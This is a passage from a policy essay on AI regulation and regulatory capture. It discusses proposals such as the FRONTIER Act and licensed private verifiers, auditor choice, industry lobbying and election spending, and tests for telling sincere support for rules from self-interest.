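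The testing example suggests why a company might want a law. Ash was willing to test for 30 days but risked losing customers to Cedar, which would test for only 6. A law requiring both to test for 30 days would remove Cedar's head start without requiring Ash to do more than it was already willing to do. Ash would support the same bill whether it was sincerely worried about safety or just wanted to slow down a rival.

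The companies' reasons matter more when the companies write the details of the rules. On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, outside evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

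The FRONTIER Act also requires an imminent risk, but the secretary's order takes effect first, and the company then has to challenge it. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay available while a judge considered the evidence. That could take weeks, and people could copy a model with downloadable weights in the first hour. The export-control letter Anthropic received in June gives it an understandable reason to want a judge involved. A court that could issue a temporary order within a day might satisfy both sides.

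Allowing unlicensed evaluators is harder to defend because the government could not disqualify one that approved everything, and companies would soon learn which evaluator that was.

Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. The company conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

### Licensed private regulators

The FRONTIER Act's verifiers resemble an older proposal. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments should decide what outcomes they want and license private companies to achieve them. Each AI developer would have to buy regulation from one of these companies but could choose which. The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of meeting the government's goals, and the government would revoke the license of any that failed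 to meet them.

This changes what companies can bargain over, because they can no longer refuse oversight. Officials also depend less on the industry's advice, since they do not need to know the best way to test a model. But a developer can choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

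The danger is greater when there are few customers. Perhaps fewer than ten developers would be large enough to need a verifier under the FRONTIER Act, so losing one could ruin a small verification company. The bill requires verifiers to show they are independent of the industry, and Congress's auditors would report on the verification market every year. The bill also shields verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. This should make more companies willing to do the work, but it removes a reason to do it carefully.

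In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modeled how governments should reward private regulators. They found that paying regulators only for catching unsafe behavior works badly, because AI companies adjust their behavior to how hard the regulators are looking, which leaves the regulators little reason to improve. They recommend rewarding regulators unless they miss something they should have caught. Under a similar rule in the FRONTIER Act, a verifier loses its license if a model it approved turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

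### Certification in return for legal protection

Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, proposed optional oversight in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorize private bodies to certify developers, and developers that chose to be certified would get protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models.

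Here protection from lawsuits gives companies a reason to agree, as the threat of legislation does in Segerson and Miceli's model. If that protection is worth the cost of 20 days of testing to each company, Cedar, which would have volunteered 6 days, would now accept 26, and so would the other two. The offer is less attractive to a company that does not expect to lose any lawsuits, and so far courts have given AI developers little reason to fear large damages for what their users do.

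The protection would prevent people harmed by the model from suing its developer. If companies captured the certifying body, they would have both easy standards and immunity, and the public would be worse off than with no law at all. The government could limit this risk by withdrawing protection from any company that misled its certifier.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Both the FRONTIER Act and the September accord let the developer choose its auditor. The bill bans financial ties between the two and pay that depends on the audit's result, but an auditor would still want to be hired again. The Commerce Department could copy the Gujarat audit experiment by collecting a fee from each large developer and assigning auditors at random, since it would already charge developers a registration fee under the bill.

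If developers could not choose their auditors, the only reward they could offer a lenient one would be a later job. They would also lose their say over who sees their most valuable secrets, and would probably resist for that reason alone. Developers would have a reason to try to influence whoever assigns the auditors, although a random draw would leave that person less discretion.

Politics may be a bigger obstacle. In 2010 the Senate voted 64–35 to have a board assign credit rating agencies to the banks that needed ratings. House and Senate negotiators replaced the measure with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the system.

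### Seats for public-interest groups

In *Tripartism* (1991), law professor Ian Ayres and criminologist John Braithwaite proposed giving a public-interest group access to all the information the regulator has, a seat in its negotiations with companies, and the same right as the regulator to sue a company. A company would then gain less by winning over an official, because the group could sue if the official did nothing.

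Civil society groups had no such power under the European code of practice. In the Do Not Track talks, they could hold up the whole standard. Ayres and Braithwaite's version avoids that problem if the regulator can still decide when a group disagrees.

Companies could capture the group too, for instance through donations, or its leaders could hold up a sensible agreement to please their own supporters. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting rival groups compete for the seat. This is awkward in AI policy because some policy groups take money from AI companies or their founders, and much of the evidence about hacking and biological weapons is secret. State attorneys general would have a somewhat similar role under the FRONTIER Act, since they could see many of the reports and bring cases when federal officials did not.

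### A rule that applies if talks fail

Congress could also let companies negotiate but decide beforehand what happens if they do not agree. In the testing example, suppose a statute required 60 days of testing starting on a set date unless the three companies and an agency agreed on something else. Cedar thought the original bill had only a 10% chance of passing, but this rule would already be law, so Cedar would have no reason to hold out for 6 days. The agency could refuse anything less protective than 60.

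The EU's AI Act has a rule of this kind. If the code of practice had not been ready by August 2025, or had been inadequate, the Commission could have written common rules itself. But some officials were so keen for companies to sign the code that the threat became much weaker.

Companies would try to weaken the default rule. If they persuaded Congress to require only 5 days, no company would agree to more than 5, which is less than Cedar would have volunteered when it only feared a 60-day bill. They could also lobby to postpone the date, as happened with the EU's rules on high-risk uses. A strong default can also be too strict. If the agency preferred the 60 days to any compromise, it could let the talks fail.

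### The case against mandates

Opponents of a federal law mostly argue that it would slow American companies down. Johnson said that companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. This is a serious objection to the Sanders–Casar ban, but it applies less to a bill that requires a framework and an audit, which the leading companies have already promised to have.

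Small companies are a harder problem, because a rule that would barely affect OpenAI could put a startup out of business. The FRONTIER Act mostly addresses this with spending thresholds, under which a developer that had spent less than $1 billion would mainly have to publish reports on its models and disclose incidents. But its definition of a frontier model counts the computing used in the original training as well as in later changes, so a startup that adapted a large downloaded model might legally count as a frontier developer.

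Rules can also go out of date quickly. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it. If better methods allowed a company to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the act would not cover that model until Congress amended it. Other parts would be easier to update, because the Commerce Department would have to review the framework requirements every year and verifiers would have to keep their methods current.

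The most troubling objection is that officials could use power over AI models to punish a company they disliked or help one they favored. The president can fire the commerce secretary at will. To guard against misuse, the FRONTIER Act would require the secretary to give reasons and notify Congress within three days. The company could also get a hearing at which the secretary would have to produce the evidence.

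However, until the secretary issued a final order, courts could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. The controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. Under this bill, a secretary could suspend a model for that long, obtain concessions and withdraw the order before any judge reviewed the evidence. Allowing an emergency appeal within a few days would fix most of this problem.

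The risk of misuse also exists without a new law, as the letter to Anthropic showed. The FRONTIER Act would remove some of the government's current freedom, because officials, including the president, could restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's procedures. An administration that wanted to avoid those procedures could give a different reason, such as the risk of foreign espionage, and use export law again.

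## How much of the pattern is capture

Any federal AI law will face the same pressures that shaped earlier measures. The table compares those earlier measures by who had to agree, which statute officials could use, how precise the duty is, who checks it and what the penalty is.

| Measure | Who had to agree | Statute available | Precision of the duty | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
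| Do Not Track, 2012 | Advertisers and privacy advocates | None on tracking | Low | Federal Trade Commission, for false claims | None of its own |
| Pipeline security orders, 2021 | No company | 2001 transportation security law | High | Transportation Security Administration | Fines |
| White House pledge, 2023 | Each company | None | Low | The companies | None |
| Reporting duty, 2023 | No company | Defense Production Act | High | Commerce Department | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison |
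| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Each company | None | High on the publication date, low on safety limits | The companies | None |
| EU AI Act and its code | No company for the Act; each signatory for the code | The Act | Medium | AI Office, with some outside evaluators | Up to 3% of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Legislators and the governor | SB 53 | High on publishing and reporting, low on safety limits | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
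| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Legislators and the governor | The RAISE Act | High on publishing and reporting, low on safety limits | Attorney general and a new state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Each developer | None on licensing | Low | National Security Agency and others | None |
| Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | No company | Export Control Reform Act | High, but with no published standard | Commerce Department | Up to $1 million and 20 years in prison |
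| White House accord, September 2026 | Each company | None | Low | Auditors the company chooses | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Each signatory | None | Low | Nobody in particular | None |

Only a law can authorize a fine, so almost by definition, every measure with its own penalty is based on a statute. This fact does not explain why legislatures passed so few statutes.

The column on precision is more informative. Officials and companies have agreed on exact dates for publishing documents, and legislators have set exact deadlines for reporting incidents. But none of the ten AI measures specifies how dangerous a model can be before its developer must hold it back. Company influence might explain why the state laws don't set this limit. A lack of legal power cannot explain it, since the legislatures of California and New York both passed a ban on unreasonably risky releases before their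 governors objected.

### A standard of proof

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss think people see capture far too easily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they compare the usual evidence to a murder case in which neighbors heard the victim arguing with his son a few days earlier. The son is a reasonable suspect, but the argument is not enough to convict him.

They ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

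- what the public interest required, stated so that someone could prove the statement wrong
- that policy moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's
- that the industry meant to cause this change and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

Evidence that an industry benefited from a rule is not enough to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll, who warned that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. They require proof of intent, and acknowledge that this may cause researchers to miss real cases, but they consider false accusations of capture the more common error.

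Regulatory capture can be weak or strong. Under weak capture, companies have reduced the benefits of a regulation, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it entirely.

The public interest is the hardest part to define. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that researchers could look at the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. Capture would then mean that companies had steered policy away from a statute's purpose. This test works fairly well for the European code of practice, because legislators had already passed the AI Act, but not for most federal AI policy in the United States, because Congress has not passed a law on frontier models.

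### The strongest and weakest cases

The best evidence of capture concerns California's SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom's expert group had supported outside evaluation of AI companies, and its view is a measure of the public interest that did not come from the industry. Legislators then removed the audits from the bill and weakened other provisions, and their own committee recorded that they did this to address opposition concerns. Anyone who disagrees that this was capture could try to show that the audits would have cost more than they were worth.

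For Carpenter and Moss, capture requires an industry to "actively and knowingly push regulation away from the public interest," and there is still no proof of that intent. Trade groups may have sincerely believed the bill would damage innovation, and companies seldom write down that a rule would be good for the public and bad for them. Legislators also trade amendments for support on bills of every kind. The audits would not have started until 2030, so legislators gave up little by dropping them.

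If SB 53 was a case of capture, the capture was weak, because Californians are probably still better off with the law than without it. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and fines those that don't follow them.

The 2023 White House pledge is the weakest case for capture under this standard, even though officials and executives negotiated it in private and it has no penalties. There is no public record of a stricter draft that companies persuaded officials to abandon, so nobody can show that companies changed the policy. Three months later, the same administration imposed a reporting duty on large developers without needing their consent. Companies might have kept Congress from acting in the first place, but that is a separate claim about Congress and needs its own evidence.

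The June 2026 executive order falls somewhere between these cases, because the draft was already voluntary before a few phone calls led President Trump to cancel the signing.

### Interviews with policy experts

Companies exert most of their influence on policy in private, so one way to study it is to ask people who work close to policymaking. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in early 2024 with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

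| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding researchers or supplying their computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding unfavorable facts and promoting favorable ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials' respect for executives' expertise or fame | 7 |
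| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Money or favors for politicians | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying the work of official bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more material than they can read | 1 |

Companies can set the agenda without changing officials' minds. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds," where they have most of the data. Another expert worried that companies' own safety policies and the White House pledge had, in effect, set the agenda for regulation. If legislators begin with what companies already do, they may never seriously discuss a stricter rule, and researchers would then find no deleted text showing the companies' influence.

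Most of the experts feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none, the opposite of the entry barriers Stigler wrote about. But most did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues caution against concluding that they had. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed and see AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

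The counts show how many experts considered a channel important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The sample was small and not random, and the list may have prompted some of the answers. The study also covered only harmful influence. The experts disagreed about what the public interest was, naming 14 goals for regulation, and only preventing harm came up in more than half of the interviews.

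### Evidence in public comments

Another approach is to study what companies tell agencies on the record. US agencies often ask for written comments before writing a rule or guidance. Critics worry that companies could use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, checked whether this happens. They found 40 requests for comment on AI from ten federal agencies, which had drawn 13,698 comments. Removing duplicates, mass mailings and comments shorter than two pages left 2,664. They used a language model to extract every citation, checked its output against hand-labeled passages, and sorted the sources into research, law, government material and websites. They then compared different kinds of commenters, adjusting for comment length.

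Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organization. In comments of the same length, universities, advocacy groups, governments and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research about eight times as often as businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses, so companies may be leaving legal arguments to the groups that represent them.

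More than half of the commenters that Tran and colleagues checked for self-citation had cited their own organization's work at least once. But 38 of the 779 accounted for 55% of the self-citations, and more of those 38 were advocacy groups than businesses.

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information. This is evidence against one version of the theory, though citations are an imperfect measure of such capture. A company that has tested an unreleased model may know things that nobody has published, and it can assert them without citing a source. Officials who have to take the company's word may depend on it more than if it had cited 20 papers they could read.

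The study also did not measure what agencies did with the comments. Tran and colleagues mention separate research by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules, which found that agencies left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the times they cited a comment. Companies may get better results from private meetings than from public comments.

### Safety research as an argument against rules

Companies can also use their safety work to argue that they do not need regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) focuses on evaluations, the tests developers use to look for dangerous abilities. Companies describe these tests as rigorous when they promise to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, but the same companies often say the science of testing is too young when legislators propose a binding rule. In 2024, Anthropic wrote of California's SB 1047 that the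 "nascency" of this science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." OpenAI had made a similar point to the federal government the year before.

Yew and Judge think these arguments reinforce each other. Because the science is young, governments and companies fund more of it, and the growing body of research makes voluntary testing look more respectable. The wait for better science could go on indefinitely, since researchers can always improve a test.

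The two positions may be consistent. A smoke alarm that sometimes fails is worth having at home, but a city might reasonably hesitate to fine people based on its readings. Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless or that companies are insincere. After legislators amended SB 1047, Anthropic decided that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

It would help to see whether a company that considers the science too young for binding rules accepts rules that do not depend on that science, such as a duty to report accidents. Anthropic supported SB 53, which consists largely of such duties. The trade groups that opposed the bill had less reason to complain about immature tests, because it does not require any particular test. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* draws a similar contrast between the federal testing agreements, which leading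 companies accepted, and SB 1047, which much of the industry fought.

### Lobbying and election money

AI companies have quickly increased their political spending. According to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, up 61% from a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

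Older technology companies still spend more individually on lobbying. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same three months, the most of any large technology firm. In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, close to their usual amounts. Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, and OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million. These half-year figures come from a Financial Times report that Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* summarizes. All of these companies also lobby on other subjects, such as data centers.

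By late September 2026, AI developers, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the midterm elections, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). That was about ten times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had spent on federal lobbying so far that year. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, and to groups that do not disclose their donors. Donations came up as an important channel of influence in only four of the interviews Wei and colleagues had held earlier, which suggests that their role has grown quickly.

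*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the super PACs backed by OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz want to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them. One of them, Leading the Future, chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first announced target. Such a campaign could lead many other legislators to decide that an AI bill isn't worth the trouble. This effect would be hard to measure, since a bill that nobody introduces leaves no record.

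These sums are good evidence that the industry is trying to influence policy, but they don't show what it achieved or that the whole industry wanted weaker rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation."

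### The accusation against Anthropic

Anthropic's support for regulation has led to an accusation of capture. In October 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay about his fear of where AI development was heading. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, replied on social media that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he believed was damaging startups.

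Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a week later in a public statement. He pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million from most of its duties. He said that Anthropic had no reason to harm startups because they were among its most important customers, and that it would prefer a single federal standard to a collection of state laws.

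Sacks's theory has some basis. Stigler would have expected an established company to favor rules that cost its rivals more than itself. One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested that large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law, so that they would have little new to do while competitors had to catch up. Anthropic already had a detailed safety policy when California began to require one.

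SB 53 fits the theory poorly, however. Most of its costs fall on Anthropic's large rivals, such as Google and OpenAI, which can easily afford them. Another expert thought that the idea of using regulation to keep out competitors "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs," because the expense of building a model already keeps most of them out. Dean Ball, who opposes centralized AI regulation, wrote in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. He worries more that other groups, such as lawyers and health care companies, might use an AI regulator to protect themselves from the technology.

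Sacks also overstated Anthropic's influence on state legislation. Many state AI laws concern subjects such as hiring, chatbots and faked images, which have little to do with frontier models.

Sacks's critics could accuse him of capture in turn, because he was a venture capitalist who kept some of his technology investments while in office under ethics waivers. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Reverse regulatory capture*, uses its title to name the tactic of opposing regulation by alleging capture. But that label can be just as lazy as the original one, because the word "capture" explains nothing if both supporting and opposing a rule count as signs of it.

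### How to tell sincere support from self-interest

A company's support for a rule that also benefits it is weak evidence about its motives. In the testing example, a law requiring equal testing would help Ash compete with Cedar, whatever Ash's motives. Ash's response to a law that added 40 days to every company's current testing would be better evidence, because that law would give Ash no advantage over Cedar. If Ash still supported it, competitive advantage would probably not be its main motive.

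Real companies sometimes face similar choices. If a company supported a duty that its rivals already met but it did not, that would be decent evidence of sincerity. If a company kept supporting the same rule after falling behind in the market, that would also be informative.

Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Researchers could therefore also use private documents, comparing a company's speeches with the amendments its lobbyists request. Anthropic's leaked federal bill allows a partial comparison. It would have created binding duties, in line with the company's public statements, but its details were easier on developers than those of the main bill in Congress. This fits a company that sincerely wants a law and also wants its terms to be acceptable to the company.

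The number of new developers that reach the frontier after a law takes effect would provide further evidence. If SB 53 was designed to protect large companies, fewer should do so than before, and some that fall short should give the law's costs as a reason. But there are so few frontier developers that a pattern could take years to appear.

### Other explanations

Even without improper influence, a president's own beliefs could keep AI policy voluntary. President Biden imposed a reporting duty and President Trump revoked it, although the leading companies were mostly the same under both. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes opposition to AI regulation as a cornerstone of Trump's policy, yet his administration intervenes in the industry case by case, with few published standards. This looks more like a preference for official discretion, which fixed rules would limit, than a belief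 in leaving companies alone.

The administration's treatment of Anthropic also counts against the idea that AI companies as a group control the administration. The Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. In March 2026 a federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction in that dispute, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. Some of Anthropic's competitors may have had more influence, but that would be favoritism toward particular firms. The administration's beliefs are also hard to separate from an outlook it shares with industry, since Trump took advice on AI from Sacks, who came from venture capital.

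Competition with China gives officials another reason to avoid rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice," the belief that a country can make itself safer by dropping any safeguard that might slow its companies down. Abiri thinks this is a mistake and that the security risks call for stronger regulation. Several experts told Wei and colleagues that companies encourage the belief, but officials do not seem to hold it only for the companies' benefit. The chip rule of November 2026 restricts sales that American companies wanted to make. But the administration had earlier allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China, so its concern about China has not always outweighed business interests.

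Division in Congress explains much of the lack of binding rules, but it has also blocked what much of the industry wanted, including every attempt since 2025 to pass a law overriding state AI laws. If companies controlled Congress, at least one of those attempts should have succeeded. Still, deadlock favors companies that dislike federal rules over people who want them, and a company has to do much less to stop a bill than to pass one.

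Scarce expertise is a weaker explanation for the absence of binding rules. The EU's AI Office had only 40 people working on AI safety, and California's legislature had no laboratory to test models, but both places have binding laws. A lack of expertise probably better explains why those laws let companies choose their own tests and safety limits.

Officials may also not know what to require. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that a model's scores on safety tests do not predict how it will behave after release, so regulators cannot use them the way car regulators use crash tests. If so, a law that set a passing score could give the public false confidence, regardless of any lobbying. This is a reasonable argument for leaving safety limits out of a statute for now, but it does not justify making incident reports voluntary, because a company does not need a benchmark to know that its model has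 broken into someone else's computers.
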